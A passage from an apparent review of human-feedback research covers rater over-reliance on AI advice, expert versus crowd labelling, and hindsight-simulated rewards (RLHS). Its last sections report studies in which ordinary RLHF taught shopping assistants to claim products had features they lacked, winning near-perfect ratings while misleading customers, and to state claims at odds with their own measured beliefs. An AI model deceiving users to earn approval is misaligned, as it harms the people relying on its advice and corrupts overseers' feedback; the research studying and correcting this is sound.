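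The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the questioning was useful. On the reading test, the number of turns was not significantly related to accuracy. Even so, the reanalysis shows that a team can outperform its members without anyone checking the model's reasoning.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time. Participants spent a median of about 7 minutes on each question in the first study and about 20 in the second, but the model, the questions, the pay and the access to the web also changed. In the second wave of the second study, participants could take longer than 20 minutes, but few did. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, every form of help made raters slower. The slowest group saw only search results, and these did not make them significantly more accurate. Extra time seems to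 help only if raters have something useful to do with it, and people who have already seen an answer may use the time to find reasons to agree with it.

### Agreement with the helper

Many annotation projects have no right answers to compare labels with, so they might use agreement with a capable model instead. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much seeing a model's suggestions changes annotators' agreement with the model. Four policy experts assigned topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions already on the page. Each of the four transcripts was labelled by one expert working alone and by another who saw the suggestions.

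The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 100% means perfect agreement. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Agreement rose in all four transcripts, by 9 to 48 points. Experts who saw the suggestions also worked faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

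Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, pulling their later judgements towards what they had seen first. The suggestions did change the labels, but the experiment has no measure of the right topics that is independent of the experts and the model, so it cannot show whether the labels got better or worse. The experts may have accepted wrong topics, or noticed correct ones that they would otherwise have missed.

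Experts who agree with a model more often after seeing its labels may have become more accurate or less. Suppose a model labels 100 items yes or no and gets 70 right, while experts working alone get 80 right, with mistakes unrelated to the model's. The experts and the model then agree on 62 items. After the experts see the model's labels, they agree with it on 76. If they switched to the model's label only where it was right, their accuracy rises to 94%. If they instead copied its label without thinking on 37 items chosen at random, their accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

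An earlier stage of the experiment offers some evidence that the model's suggestions can do harm. The four experts first drew up the list of topics, two with GPT-4's suggestions and two without. The two with suggestions mostly regrouped or deleted the model's topics and added few of their own. The final list, which all four agreed on, contained five topics that were entirely absent from the model's suggestions, including policing and surveillance. If all four experts had started from the model's list, they might have missed those five.

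### Does evidence help more than a verdict?

These results suggest distinguishing help that gives raters evidence, such as a contract clause or a quotation, from help that gives them a verdict, such as a statement that a response is wrong. Raters can adopt a verdict without reasoning, but they can use evidence to reach their own conclusion. If this difference matters, evidence should improve labels even when the helper's conclusion is wrong, while verdicts should improve them only when the helper is right.

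Jain and colleagues' results mostly support showing raters evidence rather than verdicts. When the AI was wrong, quotations did not detectably lower raters' accuracy, but a verdict shown with reasoning or a confidence score did. A bare verdict also lowered accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount, so raters may defer most when a verdict comes with apparent support. Overall accuracy was 73.3% with quotations and 69.8% with reasoning and verdicts. This difference was not statistically significant, so the case for evidence rests mainly on what happened when the AI was wrong.

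Raw search results are also evidence, but they did not help, which suggests that the quotations worked because the AI had already picked out the relevant passages. However, an assistant that quoted only the sources on one side would push raters towards its conclusion without stating it. The experiment doesn't test this danger, because the DeepMind assistant searched for information both for and against each claim.

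The order in which raters see things also matters. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants looked for evidence only after reading a verdict, and the search made them surer of it. One remedy is to ask raters for their own judgement first, which reduced over-reliance on AI in earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded a first guess and still moved strongly towards the AI's answer. A first guess probably offers little protection to people who know almost nothing about the subject. Giving them the evidence before any verdict might work better, though neither experiment tested this.

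Critiques mix evidence with verdicts. A rater can check "The contract charges a fee for early repayment, in clause 14" in a minute, but accepting "This advice is careless" means trusting the critic. Experiments that treat all critiques as one kind of help don't separate the effects of evidence and verdicts.

### A clean experiment on raters

A better experiment on the loan example would randomly assign raters to four groups, which all judge the same pairs of responses. One group would see only the responses. The second would also see the clause on early repayment, the third an equally long clause about something else, and the fourth an AI's judgment of which response is better. The irrelevant clause controls for the extra reading time and for the hint that raters should look for a problem. Some contracts would have no fee, so that raters who always choose the warning about a fee don't appear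 well informed.

The researchers must know which response is better from a source other than the helper. In this case they can find the answer in the contract. For other questions they can plant an error in one response, as Saunders and colleagues did with their misleading summaries, or ask specialists who have unlimited time and haven't seen the AI's output. They should include enough pairs on which the AI's note is wrong and report accuracy on those pairs separately. They should also report how well raters would have done by accepting every note, since in Recchia and colleagues' studies that rule matched or beat the average participant.

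To study time limits, the researchers would randomly give raters in each of the four groups either three or fifteen minutes. They could then see whether extra time helps only raters who have the relevant clause.

Such experiments need many labels. If help raises accuracy from 67% to 73%, as quotations did at DeepMind, each group needs about 900 independent labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. In practice, more are needed because labels from the same rater, or on the same pair, tend to resemble each other. Repeating the experiment with practised raters adds to the cost, but the later DeepMind results show why this is necessary.

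The same design works for other facts that might change a rater's mind, such as whether a company paid for a recommendation. When a pair has no right answer, the design can still measure how much a fact changes the votes, but it can't show whether the change brings them closer to what users would want.

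## Domain experts as annotators

Giving raters more facts helps only if they can use them, so developers also hire people who already know the subject, such as doctors and software engineers. Expert labels cost more than crowdworkers' labels, so many projects use experts for only part of the data. Experts often disagree with crowdworkers, but they also disagree with each other. Only part of the difference between experts' and crowdworkers' ratings comes from knowledge that users would want raters to apply.

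### Choosing experts and using their judgement

A project first has to decide who counts as an expert. For MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 response pairs, experts needed a graduate degree in the relevant domain, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people, judged each pair. They recorded which response was better overall and by how much, and also compared the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Because both groups judged the same pairs, researchers can compare their labels directly.

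NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is larger and sorts its prompts by subject. It contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, experience as software engineers for programming prompts, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts. For the remaining 46% of comparisons, on general topics, the requirements were lower. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and gave a short reason. They could use a search engine to check facts but not a language model.

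The published ratings agree closely. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, is 0.894 for science, 0.897 for programming and 0.896 for general prompts. But Wang and colleagues calculated these figures after removing much of the disagreement, so they don't show how often specialists agreed before filtering. For each pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose five engineers rate a pair −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, and the final label is a clear win for the first response, although two of the five engineers preferred the second. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators favoured opposite responses by more than a slight margin on 24% of pairs.

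Experts can also write scoring criteria for others to apply. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. The median conversation has 11 criteria. GPT-4.1 checks each response against them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a response's score is the points it earns divided by the points available.

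A lawyer could do the same for the question about repaying a loan early. A response might earn 8 points for warning about a possible fee and 4 for saying where to find it in the contract, and lose 6 for recommending repayment without any check. A response that gives the warning but not the location would earn 8 of the 12 available points, or 67%.

Once physicians have written criteria, researchers can apply them to new responses with little extra work. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request. But the physicians had to anticipate what would matter, so a response may contain a serious mistake that no criterion covers.

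### How often physicians agree

To check the automated grader, OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether responses met 34 criteria shared across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether a given response met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians' kappa is a little under 0.4.

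HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement among physicians, and agreement in the same range between GPT-4.1 and physicians. These figures are lower than the 77.5% implied by the number of split cases, probably because the measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones. The similar ranges support using GPT-4.1 as a grader, but they don't show that either the model or the physicians are right.

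Borgohain and Mariathas found that matching physicians to cases in their own specialty had no detectable effect on disagreement. The test was weak, however, because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref allows a more direct test of whether hiring experts changes the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an August 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, compares MultiPref's expert and crowd labels. The two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The expert and crowd labels differed on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

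This selection leaves out all the contested pairs, on which expertise might matter most. Jha calls 9.2% a floor for that reason, but the figure for the whole dataset depends on how an analyst treats a split within a group. If a split counts as a tie, the two groups pick opposite winners on only 2.5% of all pairs, because the same reversals, about 265 of them, are divided by a larger total. If a split instead counts as a win for the response listed first, the figure is 29.8%.

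Jha also does not report how often two separate pairs of experts would contradict each other, which the comparison needs as a baseline. Suppose experts and crowdworkers are equally good, and everyone independently picks the better response 82% of the time. Two experts and two crowdworkers would both be unanimous on about half the response pairs, and on about 9% of those they would pick opposite winners by chance. The 9.2% could therefore arise without any systematic difference between the groups.

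A second dataset gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. MT-Bench contains human judgements of six models, some by the researchers who built the benchmark and some by experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous within itself, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. They contradicted each other almost as often as experts and crowdworkers do, even though their training differs much less.

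### Rankings of models

In both MultiPref and MT-Bench, expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of each study's six models. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a ranking averaged over thousands of pairs. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, so matching rankings do not show that it would learn the same preferences from both groups.

The unchanged ranking may also be partly due to luck. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and 2.8 percentage points. Jha estimates that the gap between two models would typically shift by 2.6 points (one standard deviation). Two of the six models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places.

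Ranking more models over the same range of win rates puts neighbours closer together, so the order is more likely to change. If ten models were spread evenly over that range, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. There would be about a 14% chance that all nine pairs keep their order, and so about an 86% chance that the ranking changes. With twenty models, that chance would be 99.97%.

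These probabilities assume that the shifts are roughly normal and independent between models. Jha supports this by noting that the same calculation gives a 28% chance that the ranking of six models will change, and that resampling the real data also gives 28%. But the calculation spaces the six models 4 points apart, whereas the real gaps range from 0.8 to 11.1 points. The 28% is also lower than the 38% chance that the two closest models will swap, even though any such swap would change the ranking. The match is therefore weak evidence for the exact figures, but closely spaced models would still be easier to reorder.

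### Language models agree more with the crowd

Jha also asked three open-weight language models to compare the responses in up to 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The main results cover only pairs on which a model gave the same verdict in both orders:

| Model | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference (points) | Verdict reversed when order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
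| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 23.7% |

All three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. A model's reported rate of agreement with "humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the project hired. If experts are the better guide, checking the model against crowd labels makes it look slightly better than it is.

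The effect is small and somewhat fragile. When Jha included pairs with inconsistent verdicts, as planned in advance, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the models the data were compatible with no difference. An earlier, smaller run of the second Qwen model also did not meet the standard set in advance. The models' output format mattered more than the choice of human group. When Jha changed only the format, one model agreed with its earlier verdicts on 47.2% of 500 pairs.

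The cause is unknown. Expert labels might contain more random error, which would lower any model's agreement with them. Jha first favoured this explanation but withdrew it because more consistent models should then have shown a larger gap, and they showed a smaller one. Alternatively, the models may have learned crowd preferences during training, but Jha could not test this without information about their training data.

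### Three psychiatrists and three standards

Disagreement between experts can be noise or come from different ideas of what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* by measuring raters' agreement and interviewing them. The raters were three certified psychiatrists trained in the United States. Expert A had four years' experience and worked with children and adolescents, Expert B had thirteen years' experience and worked with adults, and Expert C had eight years' experience with both.

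The psychiatrists judged 360 responses that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute practice session with the rating scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. They did not know which model had written each response.

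Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the AI's limits, to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Ratings differed more on responses about suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (0.46 points).

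The researchers attribute the disagreement to clinical philosophy for two reasons. The first is that the disagreement was consistent in direction. Expert A scored a response higher than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On boundaries, Expert C scored 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored a 4.

The second reason is that the psychiatrists could explain their standards. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C paid most attention to cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only when a response explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. More practice with the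 scales would not settle this disagreement about boundaries, and averaging the two experts' scores would represent neither view.

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards on boundaries, but this would probably affect preference labels less than the intraclass correlations suggest. The form of intraclass correlation that the researchers used falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the responses in the same order. A constant difference in strictness has no effect when each rater only picks the better of two responses. The correlation also falls when the responses are of similar quality, because there is less real variation to detect.

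The account of Expert C's philosophy also contains a contradiction. Jafari and colleagues say that Expert C saw the most potential harm in the responses, citing average harm scores above 4.7. But on the scale in their appendix, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so these scores would mean that Expert C saw very little.

The researchers also couldn't measure how much of the disagreement was noise, because no psychiatrist rated the same response twice. Borgohain and Mariathas face the same problem with HealthBench. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' overall strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Specific yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for something like boundaries, although the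 two projects also differed in their subjects and responses.

### Professional taste

An expert who understands a subject well can still prefer a response that a well-informed user would not, partly because of professional taste. An engineer, for example, may prefer code that follows the conventions of the trade even when the user only needs a script that works once.

HelpSteer3 offers some evidence of how such preferences pass into a reward model. Wang and colleagues told the engineers to consider whether code was correct, had enough comments and followed established styles. They then trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on RM-Bench, a set of paired correct and incorrect responses. A model trained only on the engineers' labels chose the correct response 94.0% of the time when it was longer or more elaborately formatted, but only 52.2% of the time, little better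 than guessing, when the incorrect response was. A model trained on the general labels scored 90.4% and 67.5% in the same two cases.

On coding questions from JudgeBench, another benchmark, where only correctness counts, the model trained on engineers' labels scored 54.8% and the one trained on general labels scored 59.5%. The difference is two of 42 questions, so it doesn't show that engineers are worse judges of code. The engineers were also following the project's instructions, so the results don't show how much of the labeling reflected their own taste. Many users also benefit from readable code, especially if they need to change it later.

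### The curse of knowledge

Experts also find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named this problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They asked people who knew companies' actual earnings to estimate what less informed people had forecast. The estimates leaned towards the actual earnings, even though participants would have made more money by ignoring that information. Trading in an experimental market roughly halved the error.

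In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Hinds found a similar problem with practical skills. People with more expertise in a task were worse at predicting how long beginners would take to do it, and usually guessed too low. Techniques meant to correct these underestimates did little to help them. People with intermediate experience may have made better predictions.

A lawyer comparing two answers about a loan might prefer "Check the agreement for a prepayment charge" because it is brief and correct. A borrower may not know what a prepayment charge is, where to find it or how to tell whether it outweighs the interest saved by repaying early. The lawyer fills in this knowledge without noticing and rates the answer as complete.

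Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In their guidelines, they told annotators to mark down a highly technical answer if an average adult would struggle to follow it and a much more accessible one was possible. But the annotators still had to judge what an average adult would find difficult, and Hinds found that experts make this kind of judgement badly. Asking laypeople to explain an answer in their own words, or to say what they would do next, would test their understanding directly.

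### Knowing the subject but not the person

The best answer to many questions depends on facts about the user that a rater's professional training can't supply. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had only one message and one reply to go on. Expert B said that the same response could help one patient and harm another, and that each rater might be imagining a different person.

Results from HealthBench suggest that this problem is common. Separate panels of physicians had labelled some of its prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians therefore seem to disagree more when they lack information about the patient's situation than when medical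 knowledge is unsettled. However, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other causes.

Doctors can misjudge what their patients want. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reported that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer considered keeping their breast a top priority, but only 7% of patients said so. Doctors also thought that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. These figures cover one disease, and the size of the error may differ elsewhere. But the doctors already had ample medical knowledge, so more medical training would probably not have corrected their view of what patients wanted.

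An annotator who has never met the user is in a worse position, because they may substitute a typical client's priorities or their own when the user hasn't said what matters to them. HelpSteer3 avoids some of these cases by instructing annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They would probably skip the question about repaying a loan early, so the dataset provides little evidence of how well its specialists judge such advice.

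### Which part of the gap is correction?

Expert labels can differ from ordinary ones because experts know more facts, apply them more skillfully, have professional tastes, or guess wrongly about the user. Some of the difference can also be noise. Only knowledge and skill can correct an ordinary rater's mistake, and only where the user would want them applied. A developer can estimate part of this correction by giving ordinary raters the facts the experts relied on and measuring how much the raters' votes change.

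In the earlier loan example, 70% of ordinary raters preferred the confident yes before seeing the contract, and 40% preferred it afterward. Suppose that only 25% of lawyers prefer it. On the reward model's logarithmic scale, the gap between ordinary raters and lawyers is 0.85 + 1.10, or about 1.95. Showing raters the contract closes 1.25 of this gap, or 64%. If the clause is genuine and the raters understood it, we have good reason to treat this part as correction.

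The remaining 0.69 is harder to interpret. Lawyers may realise that the fee applies only in the first two years, which ordinary raters missed even with the clause in front of them, or they may just like cautious answers. The developer could explain how the clause works to another group of ordinary raters and see whether the gap shrinks again. The explanation should not reveal which response the lawyers preferred, since raters tend to defer to a verdict. Any gap that remains after a clear explanation is more likely to reflect taste or assumptions about the borrower, although a short explanation cannot convey everything a lawyer knows.

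Written criteria make this easier because they show what the expert wanted. "Mentions the fee in clause 14" rests on a fact that anyone can check, but "Recommends consulting a lawyer" may reflect either knowledge of the risks or a professional habit that costs the user money. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated its analysis without the criteria about seeking or referring to medical care, and developers could do the same to see how much a score depends on one kind of professional advice. Such criteria may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's shared criteria, and by majority vote about 70% were value judgements rather than matters of fact or procedure. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain.

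Noise and missing information about the user need different remedies. Having more experts label each pair would reduce random error, and reporting how often two groups of experts contradict each other would show how much of it remains. But a larger panel cannot discover whether a particular borrower would rather be free of debt or keep some savings for emergencies. The developer has to ask the borrower, or train the assistant to ask. Expertise in contract law does not settle the separate question of whether an expert has the authority to overrule a borrower who understands the fee and still wants to pay it.

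## Rating a response after seeing a simulated outcome

To judge an answer about repaying a loan early, a rater has to guess what the borrower will do after reading it and what will happen next. A lawyer guesses better than most people, but a confident answer can still distort the guess. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) is meant to spare raters this guess. A simulator predicts what the user will do with a response and what will follow, and the rater sees the predicted outcome before rating the response.

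Liang, Hu and colleagues developed the method at Princeton University and presented it in *RLHS* (2025). An early workshop version argued for delaying human feedback. Later versions simulate the consequences instead, because waiting takes time and it is hard to justify letting people follow bad advice to see how it turns out. Liang and colleagues published the final version in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

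### Foresight value and hindsight value

The theory separates the state of the world, s, from the user's state of mind after the conversation, z. In the loan example, s includes whether the contract carries a fee, and z includes what the borrower now believes about the fee. The borrower acts on z, but what the action brings depends on s. Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards at each step after the conversation, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expected utility over N further steps is

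EU(s, z) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N], given s and z

Someone who rates at the end of the conversation doesn't know s, so they average over their own beliefs. If b(s | z) is the probability they give to each state, then

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z), summed over the possible states

A simulator has its own probabilities, P_W(s), which give

expected hindsight value = Σ P_W(s) × EU(s, z), summed over the same states

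The two formulas differ only in where the probabilities come from. In both, z affects EU, because a misled user acts on a false belief. But in the foresight value, z also sets the probabilities, so an assistant can raise the value just by making the user more optimistic.

Suppose early repayment saves the borrower $300 in interest, but 30% of contracts like the borrower's charge a $500 fee for it. After the confident yes, the borrower repays at once and either gains $300 or loses $200. After the warning, the borrower checks the contract and repays only if there is no fee, gaining $300 or nothing. Suppose also that the borrower estimates a 30% chance of a fee after the warning, but only 5% after the confident yes.

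| Response | Foresight value | Expected hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident yes | 0.95 × 300 − 0.05 × 200 = $275 | 0.70 × 300 − 0.30 × 200 = $150 |
| Warning about a fee | 0.70 × 300 = $210 | 0.70 × 300 = $210 |

The confident yes is ahead of the warning by $65 in foresight ratings but behind by $60 in hindsight ratings. The simulator in this example uses only how common such fees are, not the borrower's contract. Some of the many simulated borrowers incur the fee, and their ratings count against the confident yes. RLHS can therefore work, in principle, without privileged information about real outcomes.

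### From a conversation to a preference label

Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping assistant, and its training labels come from the following steps:

1. The assistant discusses three products with a customer, played by a larger language model. The assistant has the product descriptions and the customer doesn't.
2. The customer reasons about the conversation, then decides to buy one of the three products or nothing.
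3. The simulator gives the outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought has the 8K resolution they needed.
4. The customer compares two stores, each with its own conversation and outcome, and chooses the one with the more satisfactory service.
5. The researchers train the assistant on these choices with PPO or DPO.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step, so the customer chooses between the stores on the strength of the conversations alone.

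The assistant's advice has to influence the customer's decision, but it must not affect the simulated outcome in any other way. If the simulator's prompt contains the assistant's false claim that a television has 8K resolution, the simulator may well predict that an 8K television arrives, and the claim would then earn a good rating. In the loan example, a simulator that picked up the 5% estimate from the confident yes would again value that answer at $275. When the simulator is a language model, Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt that produces the outcome.

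They argue that the assistant then has no incentive to manipulate the simulator, because the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the assistant writes. The assistant cannot change the simulator's assumptions, but it still influences what the user does, and the simulator may overrate some actions. Suppose the simulator has no information about repayment fees. It then predicts a gain of $300 after either answer. If checking the contract costs the borrower time worth $10, the confident yes gets the higher rating, and training pushes the assistant towards that answer for every borrower.

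A simulator can be quite inaccurate without causing this problem. With the $10 cost, the warning gets the higher rating as long as the simulator puts the chance of a fee above 5%, whether the true figure is 10% or 60%. An error is serious when the simulator leaves out a danger almost entirely.

### How much of the outcome the rater sees

Liang and colleagues tested partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only part of the outcome, as a real buyer would, and oracle hindsight, in which the customer gets all the information.

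One failure case shows why it matters whether a rater sees only the item bought or all the options. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770. Option C cost $584, and its description didn't mention racks. The assistant trained on ordinary labels claimed that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said A was the only suitable model, so the customer bought A. That purchase met the rack requirement, so a rater who sees only A has little reason to complain. A rater would have to see the other two options to notice that the assistant had concealed a suitable dishwasher costing $180 less.

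Partial hindsight can therefore fail to penalize an assistant for withholding facts that the user never discovers. But it requires less simulation, because oracle hindsight must also cover the options that the user turned down.

### The error from stopping a simulation early

A simulation has to stop at some point, and some consequences may come later. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes. Suppose that rewards at every step fall within a range of width R. A simulation of N steps leaves out step N+1 and everything after it. At each omitted step, the rewards produced by two assistants can differ by at most R, so the omitted difference is at most

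R × (γ^(N+1) + γ^(N+2) + …) = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the error is at most 1.09 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50. For comparison, the largest possible difference over all steps is 10. The theorem extends this bound to votes. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model's logistic rule, with these utilities as the rewards, two responses that tie after 20 steps could split the votes anywhere between 25–75 and 75–25 once raters see all the consequences. If the responses tie after 50 steps, the split would be between 49–51 and 51–49.

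The theorem does not cover errors in the simulated steps. Suppose a simulator's estimate of the difference between two responses is off by 0.1 at every step, always in the same direction. With γ at 0.9, these errors add up to 0.89 when N is 20 and to almost 1 when N is 50. A longer simulation reduces the error from stopping early but adds more steps that can be wrong, and the later steps are probably the least accurate because each one builds on those before it.

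The theorem also does not prove that hindsight ratings are better than foresight ratings. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N is zero, which assumes that the rater ignores the future. But in their definition of foresight value, the rater looks N steps ahead and gets the probabilities wrong. The case for hindsight therefore rests on the argument about beliefs and on the experiments. In the experiments, almost everything that matters to the customer happens in one step, when they find out what they have bought, so early stopping is hardly an issue.

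### Results with simulated customers

The researchers built three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. A typical item has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a course's feedback policy. An item's description can confirm each feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 profiles for each type of product.

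The experiments measure true utility by what the customer ends up with. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. An item with the feature scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. If price matters, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. In one scenario, two televisions had 8K resolution, priced at $1,438 and $1,860. For a customer who cares about price, buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the other would score 0.77.

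The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer. For each assistant, the researchers collected 10,000 labels for training and 1,000 for validation, then tested the trained assistants on 1,200 further scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B produced the labels both with and without hindsight, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But no assistant in the study was trained on human labels, including the one trained without hindsight, which the researchers call the RLHF model.

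To justify this, Liang and colleagues compared the language model with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a model that matched the majority 74% of the time would have a 5% chance of matching it in all ten.

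The marketplace results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO are below. Ratings range from −1 to 1, and the oracle figures come from Liang and colleagues' January 2025 version.

| Training labels | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

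Ordinary training produced an assistant that customers rated at 0.97, equivalent to 4.94 out of 5. Its average utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. Hindsight training lowered the ratings but made the average utility positive. Even a perfect assistant would have an average utility below 1, because in some scenarios no item on sale has the required feature.

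Customers gave these near-perfect ratings even though they had been told to consider accuracy. They were supposed to give a 5 for clear, accurate and highly helpful information, and a 1 for misleading or incorrect information. Customers who hadn't seen the outcome could not tell which they had received, and telling raters to value accuracy does little good if they can't check it.

With DPO, ordinary training gave a rating of 0.95 and a utility of −0.51, while partial hindsight gave 0.35 and 0.18. Ordinary labels therefore did more damage under PPO, and the difference was statistically significant. One plausible reason is that PPO keeps generating new responses during training, so it has more chances to produce persuasive errors. With partial hindsight, SimPO, which also trains directly on labelled pairs, gave a rating of 0.37 and a utility of 0.16, similar to DPO.

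Liang and colleagues report that RLHS also led to higher utility than ordinary training in the restaurant and course settings. These settings have the same structure as the marketplace, with hidden features, a price and a fixed requirement, so they show that the result doesn't depend on the kind of product but are weaker evidence about other kinds of advice.

### Where the simulated outcomes came from

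It is less clear how much of the improvement came from simulation. According to the January 2025 version of the paper, the system gives the rater "ground truth information about the outcome" after the purchase. In the June 2025 version, a model instead simulates whether the item meets the customer's needs. If the rater received the correct entry from the product table, the experiment shows the value of true hindsight in an artificial shop, not the value of a simulator's predictions.

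When the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, simulated the outcomes, it was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B, and utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from ordinary training. A mediocre simulator may therefore be good enough when the alternative is to let customers rate claims they cannot check. Any simulator in this shop still needs the product descriptions, however, because general knowledge does not cover whether a made-up television has 8K resolution.

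A rater with the same descriptions could also spot a false claim without any simulated purchase. In this task, then, hindsight helps in much the same way as the fact sheets and quotations that other researchers have given to raters. It should add more when the facts are available but their consequences are hard to work out, for example when a borrower's loan, savings and tax position interact.

The simulation also requires extra computation. Generating the labels took more than two days with Llama-3.1-70B running on four graphics processors, whereas training an assistant took one or two days on a single processor.

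### What ordinary training had taught the assistant

*Machine Bullshit*, by the same Princeton group and two Berkeley colleagues, examined assistants produced by ordinary training. The researchers created 3,600 marketplace scenarios in which they controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest item. When that information ruled out the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the information didn't mention the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

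The researchers also asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about the same product facts and used its answer probabilities to measure its beliefs. These beliefs changed less than its claims did, so confusion about the products does not fully explain the change in its claims. Ordinary labels seem to have taught it to stop passing on what it knew, which is the kind of fault that a rating based on outcomes should correct. However, the measure of belief is indirect, and another language model classified the claims.

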